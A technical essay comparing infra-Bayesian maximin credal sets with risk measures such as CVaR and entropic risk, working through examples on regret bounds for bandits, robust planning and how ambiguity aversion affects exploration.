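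Appel's claim even covers a Bayesian with a concave utility function, provided that the set may contain affine measures. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair and has a utility of √x for x dollars. A concave curve is the minimum of its tangent lines, so for positive x,

√x = min over y > 0 of { x/(2√y) + √y/2 }.

If the coin pays $1 on heads and $4 on tails, the expected utility is 1.5. The worst affine measure puts a weight of 1/4 on heads and 1/8 on tails and has an offset of 0.75, which gives 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5. An agent with linear utility and a suitable set of such measures would always make the same choices as the original agent. But the original agent is uncertain only about how the coin will land, so the set is not evidence that it has doubts about the environment.

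Shah had a similar worry. Suppose the even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse Bayesian would make a small bet on 1 for the odd bits, while an agent that treats those bits as completely unknown would not bet on them at all. If the set has to both reflect reality and express risk aversion, these requirements may conflict.

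Kosoy responded with an example in which the agent has half a dollar, has linear utility and can stake any part of its money on a bit at even odds. Suppose its credal set puts the chance of a 1 between l and u. Staking x dollars on 1 leaves it with a minimum expected amount of

1/2 + x(2l − 1).

This rises steadily with x if l is above one half and falls steadily if it is below one half. The same holds for bets on 0, so the agent should stake everything or nothing. A plain credal set therefore never makes Shah's small bet uniquely best.

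We now replace the credal set with the set generated by two affine measures, one with a weight of 3 on outcome 0 and the other with a weight of 1 on outcome 1 (3δ₀ and δ₁ in Kosoy's notation). Staking x dollars on outcome 1 is worth the smaller of 3(1/2 − x) and 1/2 + x. The first falls and the second rises as x increases, so the best stake is x = 1/4, where the two are equal, and it is worth 3/4.

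A Bayesian with logarithmic utility who assigns a probability of 3/4 to a 1 would also stake a quarter of a dollar. But if a winning bet pays two to one, the affine agent stakes 20 cents and the Bayesian about 31. Some other set of affine measures would match the Bayesian at those odds too, though. Shah asked whether some aspect of reality should determine the set, since Kosoy seemed to be finding one that rationalised the behaviour.

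In reply, Kosoy distinguished plain credal sets from more general ones. A plain credal set is a claim that the true distribution is inside it. If the claim is true, the agent's expected reward is at least the value it calculated; otherwise, the agent has no guarantee. A more general set gives a lower bound on expected reward that varies with the true distribution. Kosoy suggested thinking of such a set as a fuzzy property that distributions can have to different degrees.

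In the bet, a plan with value v under the two affine measures has a reward of at least v/3 on outcome 0 and at least v on outcome 1. If the true chance of a 1 is p, its expected reward is therefore at least v(1 + 2p)/3. For the quarter-dollar stake, this bound is between 1/4 and 3/4, depending on p. Entropic risk gives the same kind of bound, since the expected reward under any distribution Q is at least the entropic value minus θ KL(Q‖P). The earlier arm has an entropic value of 0.841 at θ = 1. If its true chance of paying 1 is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the bound is about 0.688.

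This explains what the more general sets guarantee, but it does not fully answer Shah. The bounds follow by arithmetic for every p, so no fact about the bit could show that the weights should be 3 and 1 rather than, say, 2 and 1. The weights determine where the guarantee is strongest, which seems closer to a goal than to a belief. Other remarks by Kosoy in the same discussion support this reading. Kosoy mentions an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, lets a designer express almost any desired guarantee as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, and also points out that minimising worst-case regret reduces to the maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

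Plain credal sets are easier to connect to facts. A comment in the forum discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* starts from the frequentist definition of a probability as the limit of a frequency. If the frequency never converges, the convex hull of all its limit points can serve as a credal set. For the earlier coin with ever longer runs of heads and tails, this is the interval from one third to two thirds, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Ou and Bi likewise say the sets in robust planning are built from partial information the decision-maker believes is credible.

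Appel also relied on facts to answer Shah's example. A learning agent can have one hypothesis that leaves the odd bits unspecified and another that makes them partly predictable. The agent would occasionally bet on the odd bits and stop if it kept losing. Shah agreed that this seemed to make sense. Evidence can count against the second hypothesis, so the hypothesis is more than a summary of how the agent likes to bet.

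### How a risk measure's set differs from a belief

Evidence cannot count against the set behind CVaR in this way. The set always contains the reference distribution, because its density relative to itself is 1, which is within the limit of 1/α. If the reference distribution is true, the set contains the truth for every α, and no observation could show that α should be 0.05 instead of 0.5.

The set also changes with the reference distribution. At α = 0.5, an arm whose chance of paying 1 is 0.9 has a set from 0.8 to 1, but if the chance is 0.7, the set runs from 0.4 to 1. By contrast, a maximin agent that assumes a chance between 0.8 and 1 has made a claim about the arm, which is false if the chance is 0.7.

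A law-invariant risk measure also has to treat equally likely events alike. Suppose two states have the same probability under P. Swapping their rewards does not change the distribution of rewards, so it does not change ρ(X). The adversary's penalty D(Q) is the highest value of ρ(X) − E_Q[X] over all X, so swapping the probabilities that Q gives to the two states does not change it either.

For Ellsberg's urn with a prior of one third on each colour, CVaR at level 0.5 lets the adversary raise the chance of any colour to two thirds. The lowest chance of winning is then 0 for both "red" and "black", and one third for both "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The set that produced Ellsberg's choices instead fixed red at one third and let black vary. The risk measure's set cannot represent the agent's greater knowledge about red than about black. An unequal prior does not help, as the earlier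 argument from law-invariance showed.

The two attitudes can therefore be truly different despite the duality. A coherent risk measure can have any credal set, but if it is law-invariant, as CVaR is, its set must have this symmetry around a reference distribution.

The difference between the two kinds of caution may not show in choices about a single arm. The agents in the following table compute an arm's CVaR under every distribution they consider possible for it and take the lowest result.

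| Belief about the unknown arm's chance of paying 1 | CVaR level | Value of the unknown arm | Value of an arm with a known chance of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | 1 (no risk aversion) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | 5/6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three agents value the unknown arm at 0.4, although one is only ambiguity averse, one is only risk averse and one is both. An observer who knows which odds an agent accepts as given can use its value for the known arm to work out how risk averse it is, and then the lowest chance it considers possible for the unknown arm. This does not settle Hill's question of whether such an interval of possible chances expresses only belief.

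### The worst-case distribution need not generate any data

The distribution that attains the minimum comes from valuing a particular action, and it changes with the action. Suppose the agent in Shah's example gives an odd bit a 55 per cent chance of being 1 and uses entropic risk with θ = $1. At even odds, its best stake on 1 is about 10 cents.

| Bet | Worst-case chance of a 1 |
|---|---|
| No bet | 0.55 |
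| 10 cents on 1 | 0.50 |
| $1 on 1 | 0.14 |
| $1 on 0 | 0.90 |

At the best stake, the worst-case distribution makes the bit a fair coin. The agent does not believe the bit is fair. If its reference distribution is correct, about 55 per cent of the odd bits will be 1s, however long it watches. The entries in the table show how far the adversary would move the probabilities before the penalty outweighed the gain, and are not predictions.

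For a maximin agent, every distribution in the credal set is one that the environment might follow, but the worst distribution cannot replace the set. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* describes the agent's behaviour as equilibrium play in a zero-sum game against Murphy. The agent's strategy is Bayesian in the sense that it is a best response to Murphy's, but other best responses may not be equilibrium strategies. In the earlier coin bet, if Murphy has to commit first, its equilibrium strategy is an even chance of heads, because the agent could exploit any other chance by always betting on the likelier side. A Bayesian who believed in that even chance would be indifferent between always betting on heads and picking a side at random. Over the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6, however, always betting on heads guarantees only a 0.4 chance of winning, while picking at random guarantees 0.5.

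## When regret guarantees carry over and when they fail

Duality lets a CVaR agent and a maximin agent assign the same value to every arm. A regret guarantee concerns a learner, so it also depends on where the data come from, what the agent observes and which benchmark it has to match. The proofs of the CVaR bounds described earlier rely on three facts:

- Independent samples: an arm's rewards are independent draws from the distribution that defines its CVaR.
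- A fixed benchmark: the best arm is the same on every round, so the regret is a sum over pulls of worse arms.
- Continuity: a small error in the estimated distribution causes only a small error in the arm's value.

The table compares the assumptions behind three kinds of guarantee. A guarantee may fail to carry over if any of its assumptions no longer holds.

| | CVaR bandits | Maximin bandits | Robust planning with a simulator |
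|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | One fixed distribution per arm | Any distribution in the arm's credal set, possibly a new one each round | The reference model |
| Feedback | Rewards | Outcomes that can include more than the reward | Rewards and next states |
| Benchmark | Best CVaR | Highest guaranteed expected reward | Highest worst-case value near the reference model |
| Performance measure | CVaR of the arms pulled | Rewards received | Worst-case value of the policy chosen |

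### Different objectives have different best arms

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.4 and another gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, the second arm has a CVaR of 0, because the worst tenth of cases contains only zeros. A learner whose average CVaR regret vanishes must settle on the first arm, losing 0.5 per round in expected reward. If a maximin learner's hypotheses are precise, meaning that each gives every arm a single distribution, its maximin value is the highest expected reward. It therefore settles on the second arm and has a CVaR regret of 0.4 per round.

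A cleverer algorithm would not help. Every pull of the certain arm adds 0.5 to the expected-reward regret, and every pull of the gamble adds 0.4 to the CVaR regret. After N rounds,

(expected-reward regret)/0.5 + (CVaR regret)/0.4 = N.

A learner with a CVaR regret of 10,000 over a million rounds therefore has an expected-reward regret of 487,500. Its samples are independent and its estimates may be very accurate, but the guarantee fails because the two kinds of regret are measured against different arms.

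Whether the two objectives conflict depends on α. At levels above 0.1, the gamble's CVaR is 1 − 0.1/α, which exceeds 0.4 once α is above one sixth. The gamble is then better under both objectives, and a bound on one regret gives a bound on the other. At α = 0.5, the gamble leads by 0.4 in CVaR and by 0.5 in expected reward, so the expected-reward regret is 1.25 times the CVaR regret. At α = 0.2, it is 5 times the CVaR regret, and the factor grows without limit as α falls towards one sixth. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) mentions earlier work that derives its guarantees in a risk-neutral framework by assuming that the arm with the highest mean also has the best CVaR. This assumption is a legitimate condition for transfer, but it excludes the cases in which a designer would want CVaR.

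The benchmark can also change while the risk measure stays the same. *Decision Variance in Online Learning* (2018) notes that if the score is the mean-variance of the whole reward sequence, regret is no longer a sum of gaps between arms, because of the penalty for switching arms described earlier. This can slow learning. Chang and colleagues cite a lower bound on this regret, by Vakili and Zhao, that grows as N^(2/3), whereas ordinary regret need only grow as √N on the hardest problems.

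If an adversary chooses the rewards, learning can become impossible. In the problem of learning with expert advice, the learner follows one of several experts on each round and then sees every expert's reward. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) describes a result by Even-Dar and colleagues that rules out sublinear regret in this problem for mean-variance and for the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* notes that their learner has full information, so limited feedback is not the cause.

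CVaR has the same difficulty. Suppose that in the first half of a game, arm A pays 0.4 for certain and arm B pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. In the second half, either both arms pay 1 on every round or both pay 0.4 on every round. The learner sees both arms' rewards on every round of the game. The score is the CVaR at level 0.5 of the whole list of rewards, which is the average of the worse half.

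| Choice in the first half | Score if later rewards are all 1 | Score if later rewards are all 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B on a third of the rounds | 0.433 | 0.333 |

The learner must choose before it knows which amount will follow. Picking B on a third of the rounds gives the smallest worst-case shortfall from the better arm, about 0.067, which does not shrink as the game gets longer. If the score were the total reward, the second half would add the same amount for either arm, and B would be the better choice in both cases. Under CVaR, later rewards determine which earlier choice was right, so the learner has no fixed benchmark to learn about.

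### The same values, but different data

The next failure occurs even when the two agents use the same formula. With a reference chance of 0.9 and α at 0.5, the earlier arm has a CVaR of 0.8. Its minimum expected reward over the dual set, which contains every chance of at least 0.8, is also 0.8. A second arm pays 0.7 for certain, so both agents prefer the risky arm.

Now suppose nature plays a chance of 0.8 on every round. The hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.8 is true, and its maximin value is 0.8. A CVaR learner sees ones on 80 per cent of its pulls and estimates the risky arm's CVaR as 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. It settles on the certain 0.7 and loses 0.1 per round against the maximin value, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. It has no CVaR regret, because the risky arm's true CVaR is 0.6, which is less than 0.7.

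The learner has allowed for the same danger twice. The data already come from the worst distribution in the set, and CVaR then shifts the probabilities further, as if the chance might fall to 0.6. The same calculation would have been correct if the data had come from a simulator that used the reference chance.

| Source of the data | Estimated CVaR of the risky arm | Arm chosen | Expected reward when the real chance is 0.8 |
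|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a chance of 0.9 | 0.8 | Risky | 0.8 |
| Real environment with a chance of 0.8 | 0.6 | Safe | 0.7 |

Most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes the case in the first row, and Appel and Kosoy assume the case in the second. A designer therefore needs to know where the training data come from to choose a suitable α.

A CVaR guarantee does imply a maximin guarantee in one special case. Suppose all the rewards, including those that count towards the regret, come from the reference distribution P, and the hypothesis is the dual set around P. The maximin value is then the best arm's CVaR. The expected reward of any arm under P is at least its CVaR, so on each round

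maximin value − expected reward of the arm pulled ≤ best CVaR − CVaR of the arm pulled.

Summed over the rounds, the shortfall from the maximin value is at most the CVaR regret. This inequality does not bound maximin regret, because maximin regret also covers the worst behaviour the hypothesis permits, such as a constant chance of 0.8.

The converse fails even when the data come from P. If the reference chance stays at 0.9 but the certain arm pays 0.85, a learner that tracks average rewards prefers the risky arm, which averages 0.9. Its CVaR regret is 0.05 per round, since the risky arm's CVaR is 0.8. Under the hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.8, the maximin value is 0.85, so the learner earns 0.05 per round more than that benchmark. The two regrets differ, although both rules value the arms identically, because CVaR regret uses the values of the arms pulled and maximin regret uses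 the rewards received.

These failures occur because a proof for CVaR assumes that samples come from the distribution at the centre of the dual set. An environment that can choose any distribution in the set may draw them from a different one.

Kosoy remarks that the classical regret bounds for stochastic bandits, where learners track average rewards, get only slightly weaker if each arm's expected reward is fixed but the rest of its distribution may change. This does not extend to CVaR, which depends on the lower tail of the distribution, because the tail can change while the mean stays fixed.

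Suppose an arm pays exactly 0.5 on its first 10,000 pulls, and afterwards pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean never changes, but its CVaR at level 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0. A second arm always pays 0.3. A learner that maximises average reward is right to stay with the first arm. A CVaR learner that pools all its data needs about 6,700 more pulls before its CVaR estimate for the first arm drops below 0.3, even without an optimistic bonus, and by then its CVaR regret is about 2,000. If the first phase were ten times as long, the delay and the regret would be about ten times as large.

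Averaging past outcomes also fails when the mean can change. Appel and Kosoy warn that an estimator that does this may overestimate rewards by a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if an arm gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 rounds and 0 for the next 1,000, the running average overestimates the later rewards by about 693 in total. So giving a standard bandit algorithm a credal set does not make it robust if its estimator stays the same.

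### When rewards are not enough feedback

If each arm has a fixed distribution, a learner can estimate an arm's CVaR from its rewards alone. *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games* (2022) mentions an algorithm by Tamkin and colleagues that builds an empirical distribution using only the rewards from each arm and has sublinear regret.

An imprecise hypothesis may need richer feedback. The simplest imprecise hypothesis would be an inequality, such as "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.5". Kosoy reports that bandits with such hypotheses often have poor regret bounds. The published paper leaves out the argument, but a lower-bound proof in Kosoy's 2024 thesis suggests what it is. In that proof, nature returns similar feedback for almost every arm, so the agent has to search the arms one by one.

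A simplified version uses only rewards. Suppose the arms are all the directions in a D-dimensional space, and the hypothesis is an unknown direction u. Arm x guarantees an expected reward of at least half the cosine of the angle between x and u. The best arm points along u and guarantees 0.5.

If the reward always equalled half the cosine, ten pulls along perpendicular directions would reveal u in ten dimensions, because each reward would determine one of its coordinates. But the hypothesis guarantees only that the reward is at least half the cosine, so nature can give a reward of exactly 0.45 for every arm whose guarantee is no higher than that, which covers all arms more than about 26 degrees from u. The agent then learns from a reward of 0.45 only that u is not within about 26 degrees of the arm it pulled.

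| Dimensions | Share of directions that one pull can rule out | Pulls needed to cover every direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 per cent | At least 20 |
| 10 | About 0.008 per cent | At least about 12,500 |

The agent loses 0.05 on each of these pulls. In a longer game, Nature can make the loss per round smaller so that the search lasts the whole game. Kosoy's lower bound grows like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 7/9 when D = 10 and 0.9 when D = 21, and no regret bound with a fixed exponent below 1 holds for every D.

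This failure affects the continuity step. For a CVaR learner, a good estimate of the reward distribution gives a good estimate of the arm's value, but in the search problem the observed rewards do not determine the arm's guarantee. Rewards recorded as exactly 0.45 are still compatible with hypotheses whose best arms point in opposite directions.

A CVaR learner would also have to search among infinitely many arms with unrelated distributions, so the comparison is between problems with similar structure. Rewards can be enough for a learner to infer a few unknown numbers if those numbers determine the expected rewards exactly, but the learner may find out very little about them if they set only lower limits on the expected rewards.

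More feedback is not enough by itself. In Kosoy's original construction, the agent observes a whole vector on every round, but nature usually chooses a vector that points away from the arm the agent pulled, which reveals almost nothing. Richer outcomes help when they let a hypothesis be written as equations, as Kosoy's hypotheses must be. This requirement is restrictive if the agent observes only a reward, because an equation that is linear in the expected reward either determines it exactly or does not constrain it.

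The thesis avoids this problem by recording powers of the reward as well as the reward itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis might be that the average squared reward is 0.36. The average reward must then be between 0.36 and 0.6. It is 0.36 if the arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.36 and 0 otherwise, and 0.6 if the arm always gives 0.6. The agent can test the hypothesis by averaging the squares of the rewards it sees, and the hypothesis still doesn't determine the average reward.

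In the traffic example, the trip counts likewise let the agent reject a hypothesis that does not specify the split between the two destinations. The total waiting time would be much less informative, since it depends on both the number of drivers and how they happened to divide.

Equations do not guarantee fast learning, and the two parameters in Kosoy's regret bound measure what can still slow it down. One is S, the sine described earlier. An average outcome can be up to 1/S + 1 times as far from the nearest admissible outcome as from the hypothesis's surface, so a small S magnifies errors, as a small α does for CVaR.

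Kosoy's search example is a limiting case in which S approaches zero while R stays at 1. It implies that if a bound has the form √N times some function of 1/S, that function must grow faster than 1/S raised to any exponent below one half. The IUCB bound uses 1/S itself, which has an exponent of 1, so the best exponent is still unknown.

Another example in the thesis shows why the regret bound must depend on R. The outcome is a point in a disc, S is 1, and a factor λ controls how strongly the arm affects the constraint on outcomes. When λ is large, the constraint is almost the same under every hypothesis unless the agent pulls an arm nearly perpendicular to the true one. The agent again has to search, this time for a very narrow range of arms. R is at most λ + 1, and if λ is as large as N^(3/2), the regret grows in proportion to N. So any factor in the bound that depends on R must grow at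 least as fast as the cube root of R. Appel and Kosoy's improved bound still contains both R and 1/S.

### Conditions under which a guarantee carries over

Regret bounds transfer most simply when the agent is neither ambiguity averse nor risk averse. If each credal set has one member, the minimum over the set is an ordinary expectation. If the agent is also risk neutral, its CVaR level α is 1 and its CVaR is the same expectation. CVaR regret, maximin regret and ordinary regret are then equal, so a bound on one is a bound on the others. Both conditions are necessary in general. With one-member sets and α = 0.1, the first example in this section still has a regret of 0.4 or 0.5 per round on one of the two measures.

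An algorithm for expected reward can also minimise CVaR regret if the agent changes the rewards it feeds to the algorithm. Suppose the agent knows which threshold ξ in the CVaR formula is best for the best arm, and replaces each reward r with

ξ − max(ξ − r, 0)/α.

The best arm's average under these new rewards is its CVaR. Every other arm's average is at most its own CVaR, because the CVaR formula uses the best threshold for each arm. The CVaR regret is therefore at most the ordinary regret on the new rewards. In the example with the certain 0.4, the gamble and α = 0.1, the right threshold is 0.4. The certain arm's new reward is 0.4. The gamble's is 0.4 with probability 0.9 and −3.6 otherwise, which averages 0, so an ordinary learner now settles on the certain arm.

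This method requires fixed distributions, because otherwise the best threshold can change from round to round. The agent must also know the threshold or learn it along the way, as Bernstein-UCB does. The new rewards have a range of 4 instead of 1, so a regret bound that scales with the range is four times as large.

#### Finitely many arms

With finitely many arms, an algorithm for adversarial bandits also has low maximin regret, whatever the credal sets are. Kosoy mentions this as the reason for concentrating on problems with infinitely many arms. The argument is short. Let v be the maximin value under a true hypothesis, and let a be the arm that guarantees it. Imagine that nature draws a reward for every arm at the start of each round and reveals only that of the arm the agent pulls. The agent sees exactly what it would have seen otherwise. An adversarial-bandit algorithm guarantees, for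 some bound B,

expected total reward of the agent ≥ expected total reward of arm a − B.

Arm a has an expected reward of at least v on every round, whatever happened earlier, so its expected total is at least Nv. The agent's maximin regret is therefore at most B, which is of order √(AN) for A arms. This proof does not assume independent samples, and the agent doesn't need to know which hypotheses are possible.

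A guarantee that carries over can be better than that of an algorithm designed for the maximin benchmark. Suppose an agent with 10 actions repeatedly plays a zero-sum game against an opponent with 1,000, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Over a million rounds, √(AN) is about 3,200, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband designed an optimistic algorithm for such games, but its regret bound depends on both players' numbers of actions. Using the full formula, which Kosoy gives, the bound here is about 2.5 million, more than the maximum possible regret of 2 million. But the optimistic algorithm did better than a standard adversarial one in many of the experiments by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, so comparing bounds may be a poor guide to actual performance.

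However, adversarial bandits have no general bound that grows only as log N, so the transfer does not provide one. Kosoy proves such a bound for IUCB when the hypotheses are well separated. Roughly, this means that whenever an optimistic false hypothesis recommends an arm that is not optimal under the true one, the two predict outcomes for that arm that differ by at least a gap g. In a game with two actions on each side and g = 0.1, this logarithmic bound becomes smaller than √(AN) only after more than 200 billion rounds, ignoring constants.

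The argument works in only one direction, because low maximin regret does not imply low regret in hindsight, as the secret sequence example showed. The argument also does not extend to CVaR, as the game with two halves showed. The bound grows with the number of arms, so it gives no guarantee when every direction in a space is an arm.

#### Planning with a known reference model

Risk-sensitive and robust planning remain fully equivalent if the reference model is known. With the matching penalty, every policy has the same value in both problems, so a policy within 0.01 of the optimum for one is also within 0.01 of the optimum for the other.

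This can also hold for an agent that has to learn the reference model, provided that its data come from that model. Zhang and colleagues use "unknown model" to mean that the reference transition probabilities are unknown. Their algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and uses the equivalence between entropic risk and a relative-entropy penalty. Its guarantee concerns the value of the policy it produces and does not bound maximin regret, which depends on the rewards an agent receives while it learns. In the example with a certain 0.85, choosing the risky arm lowers worst-case value by 0.05 per round, but the agent's average reward is 0.05 above the maximin value.

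The equivalence also does not specify how the real environment may differ from the reference model over time. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that learn a policy in a simulator and then use it in a shifted environment. It examines when a robust version of the Bellman equation, which computes values one step at a time, gives the right answer. The equation can fail when the agent can learn about the adversary from experience.

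Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and on each round the agent wins 1 if it bets on the correct side. If nature can choose again before each bet, the agent can guarantee an average of only 0.5, by picking a side at random. The robust Bellman equation also gives 0.5 per round. But if nature must choose once and for all, the agent can watch the coin for a while and then win about 80 per cent of its bets. A policy that plans with the equation and ignores the history would earn about 0.3 less per round.

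The difference disappears if nature may choose any chance between 0.2 and 0.8. It can then fix the chance at 0.5, and the agent gains nothing by learning. The equation is also correct if nature can set the chance separately for each bet, because it can then limit the agent to a 0.2 chance of winning whichever side the agent picks. Wang and colleagues analyze these combinations systematically. For an agent that can use its history against a fixed but unknown adversary, they propose a reinforcement learning policy that becomes optimal as the effective horizon grows.

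## What learning removes and how each kind of caution changes exploration

An agent that has learned an arm's true distribution has no ambiguity left to avoid, but the arm's rewards still vary as much as before. In the earlier urn example, the chance of a red ball is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal weight on each. A smooth agent with the square root as φ values a bet that pays 1 on red at 0.467, which is 0.033 below the bet's expected payoff of 0.5.

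If ten draws with replacement produce seven reds, that result is 81 times as likely when the chance of red is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. The weight on 0.25 therefore falls to 1 in 82, and the smooth agent's discount, which is the average chance of red minus the agent's value for the bet, falls to 0.002. The table compares this with the discount of an agent that applies CVaR at level 0.5 to its predictive distribution.

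| Information about the urn | Average chance of red | Smooth discount | CVaR discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Seven reds in ten draws | 0.744 | 0.002 | 0.256 |
| The chance is known to be 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The CVaR discount shrinks at first only because the urn turns out to be favorable. Once the agent knows the chance of winning is 0.75, it values the bet at 0.5, however many more balls it sees.

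### Losing caution without finding the truth

Hashidate proves that the smooth discount disappears if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution over finitely many outcomes and the prior's support includes that distribution. The posterior then concentrates on the true distribution, and the agent's value converges to ordinary expected utility for any continuous φ.

The ambiguity discount can also disappear when the prior leaves out the truth, because the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. If the urn's real chance of red is 0.6, the agent becomes certain that it is 0.75. It then overvalues the bet by 0.15, with no discount to offset the error.

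If the real chance is 0.5, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth and the agent's beliefs never settle, because they depend only on how far one colour is ahead. After 10,000 draws, there is about a 98 per cent chance that one colour leads by at least four balls, which is enough to make the agent almost 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis. The agent is therefore nearly always confident in a wrong hypothesis, and it switches to the other wrong one whenever the other colour takes the lead. This is a serious weakness if a designer wants ambiguity aversion to protect against a bad set of hypotheses.

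The version with two penalties keeps some protection. Once the agent learns which hypothesis fits best, the penalty ξ on the weights becomes irrelevant, but the agent still applies the penalty λ to that hypothesis, which works like ordinary risk aversion. In Hashidate's formula for a Dirichlet prior, a bet's exposure to disagreement among the hypotheses is 1/(s + 1), where s is the strength of the prior and each observation adds 1 to s. With three outcomes and a uniform prior, the exposure falls from 1/4 to about 1/100 after 97 observations. If λ is 1 and ξ is 0.5, the agent initially treats small bets as if it had a single penalty of 0.8, and after those observations as if that penalty were 0.99.

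### Sets that shrink and sets that don't

Bayes' rule may not remove a maximin agent's ambiguity. Suppose its credal set contains every possible weighting of the two compositions, including one that assigns probability 1 to the composition where the chance is 0.25. Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged however many red balls are drawn, so the agent values the bet at 0.25 forever.

In 2007, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a rule that avoids this, and *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors* (Bland and Rosokha, 2021) tested it on people. The agent calculates how likely the data were under each prior. It discards any prior whose likelihood is below a set fraction of the highest, updates the others by Bayes' rule, and takes the lowest value they give the bet. If the fraction is one tenth, seven reds in ten draws raise the agent's value for the bet from 0.25 to 0.69. A smaller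 fraction makes the agent slower to give up its pessimism.

Bland and Rosokha asked 84 students to value bets on small urns before and after seeing draws from them. They classified 60 per cent of the students as Bayesian whether or not the students knew how the experimenters had filled the urn. Another 25 per cent were Bayesian when they knew and followed the multiple-priors rule when they did not. This classification depends heavily on which priors the statistical model allows. When Bland and Rosokha allowed only priors over the possible compositions, the multiple-priors rule described choices in both situations better than the Bayesian rule did. But these restricted priors fitted the choices much worse than the wider set had, apparently because many subjects did not start from the information they had been given.

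The elimination rule works here because the urn has one fixed composition. The interval bandit in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* has no such fixed fact to learn. On every round, an unknown and possibly hostile process picks a new chance that each arm pays 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if the first arm had done better a thousand times in a row.

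This experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesians that are certain of one corner of the permitted region. A Bayesian that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5 per round relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. So the result shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to greater losses, which a defender of a single prior would accept.

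The paper describes the agent's refusal to switch as the correct behaviour under Knightian uncertainty, but the problem does not require it. Over many rounds, an adversarial-bandit algorithm would also guarantee almost 0.4 per round, and if the first arm kept yielding 0.7 on average, the algorithm would earn almost 0.7. The agent can still learn from which arm has yielded more, even though it can't learn what the process will do next.

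### Exploring less and paying more for the truth

In the urn examples, the data arrived whatever the agent did. In a bandit, the agent's caution also affects how much it learns.

Economists often study this trade-off with the Gittins index. An arm's index is the sure payment per round that the agent would value as much as the option to pull the arm and stop later. For independent arms and discounted rewards, a Bayesian does best by always pulling the arm with the highest index. The index is usually above the arm's expected reward because the agent can keep an arm that does well and drop one that does badly.

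Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower indexes, so they seem to undervalue the information from experimenting. Yet they will pay more than ambiguity-neutral agents to be told an arm's true mean.

A two-round game shows how both can be true. A safe arm pays 0.45, and an unknown arm pays 1 with a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75. A Bayesian agent gives the two probabilities equal weight. An ambiguity-averse agent allows the weight on 0.75 to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and values each complete plan by its worst case over that range.

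| Plan | Bayesian | Averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the safe arm twice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Try the unknown arm, and pull it again only if it pays | 1.0375 | 0.8825 |
| Learn the true chance first, then choose | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Most the agent would pay to learn the chance | 0.1625 | 0.18 |

The averse agent never tries the unknown arm, though it would give up more reward than the Bayesian to learn the truth about it. Trying the arm risks a poor reward for weak evidence, whereas being told the truth settles the question before the agent takes any risk. The comparison reverses if the safe arm's reward is 0.5, in which case the averse agent would give up 0.15 and the Bayesian 0.1875.

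In a laboratory experiment with six two-armed bandits, Anderson elicited people's indexes and their willingness to pay for the true mean. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the willingness to pay was significantly higher. Impatience could explain the low indexes, but it does not obviously explain why the same people would overpay for information.

An averse agent can still explore. In the two-round game, it would try the unknown arm if the safe arm's reward were below 0.4375. This threshold is higher than 0.4, the agent's minimum expected reward from the unknown arm, because trying the arm also provides useful information. The Bayesian would try it if the safe reward were below 0.542. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, extend the index to agents with this mixture of pessimism about rewards and optimism about learning. In their numerical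 example, the agent behaves optimistically in some conditions and pessimistically in others.

In *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, Li (2019) proves that an index rule remains optimal for a maximin agent in a standard bandit. The agent is less willing to try an arm when that arm is more ambiguous, but more willing when the other arms are. Li notes that risk does not have this pair of effects, and suggests that ambiguity might explain why people experiment too little with new technologies and products. An arm's worst-case index is never higher than the lowest index that any single prior in the set would give it. It can be strictly lower because the agent needs one plan for all the priors, while each single-prior index assumes a plan made for that prior.

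### Noisy evidence and outside advice

Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, considers an agent that has a prior on how good a new project is but does not know the distribution of the noise in its results. In a simple version, a safe project returns 1, while the new one returns 0 or 2 plus noise. The noise averages either −0.5 or 0.5, and the agent assumes −0.5 when estimating its reward. In the final period, it chooses the new project only if it is more than 75 per cent confident in the high return. If the noise were known to average zero, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

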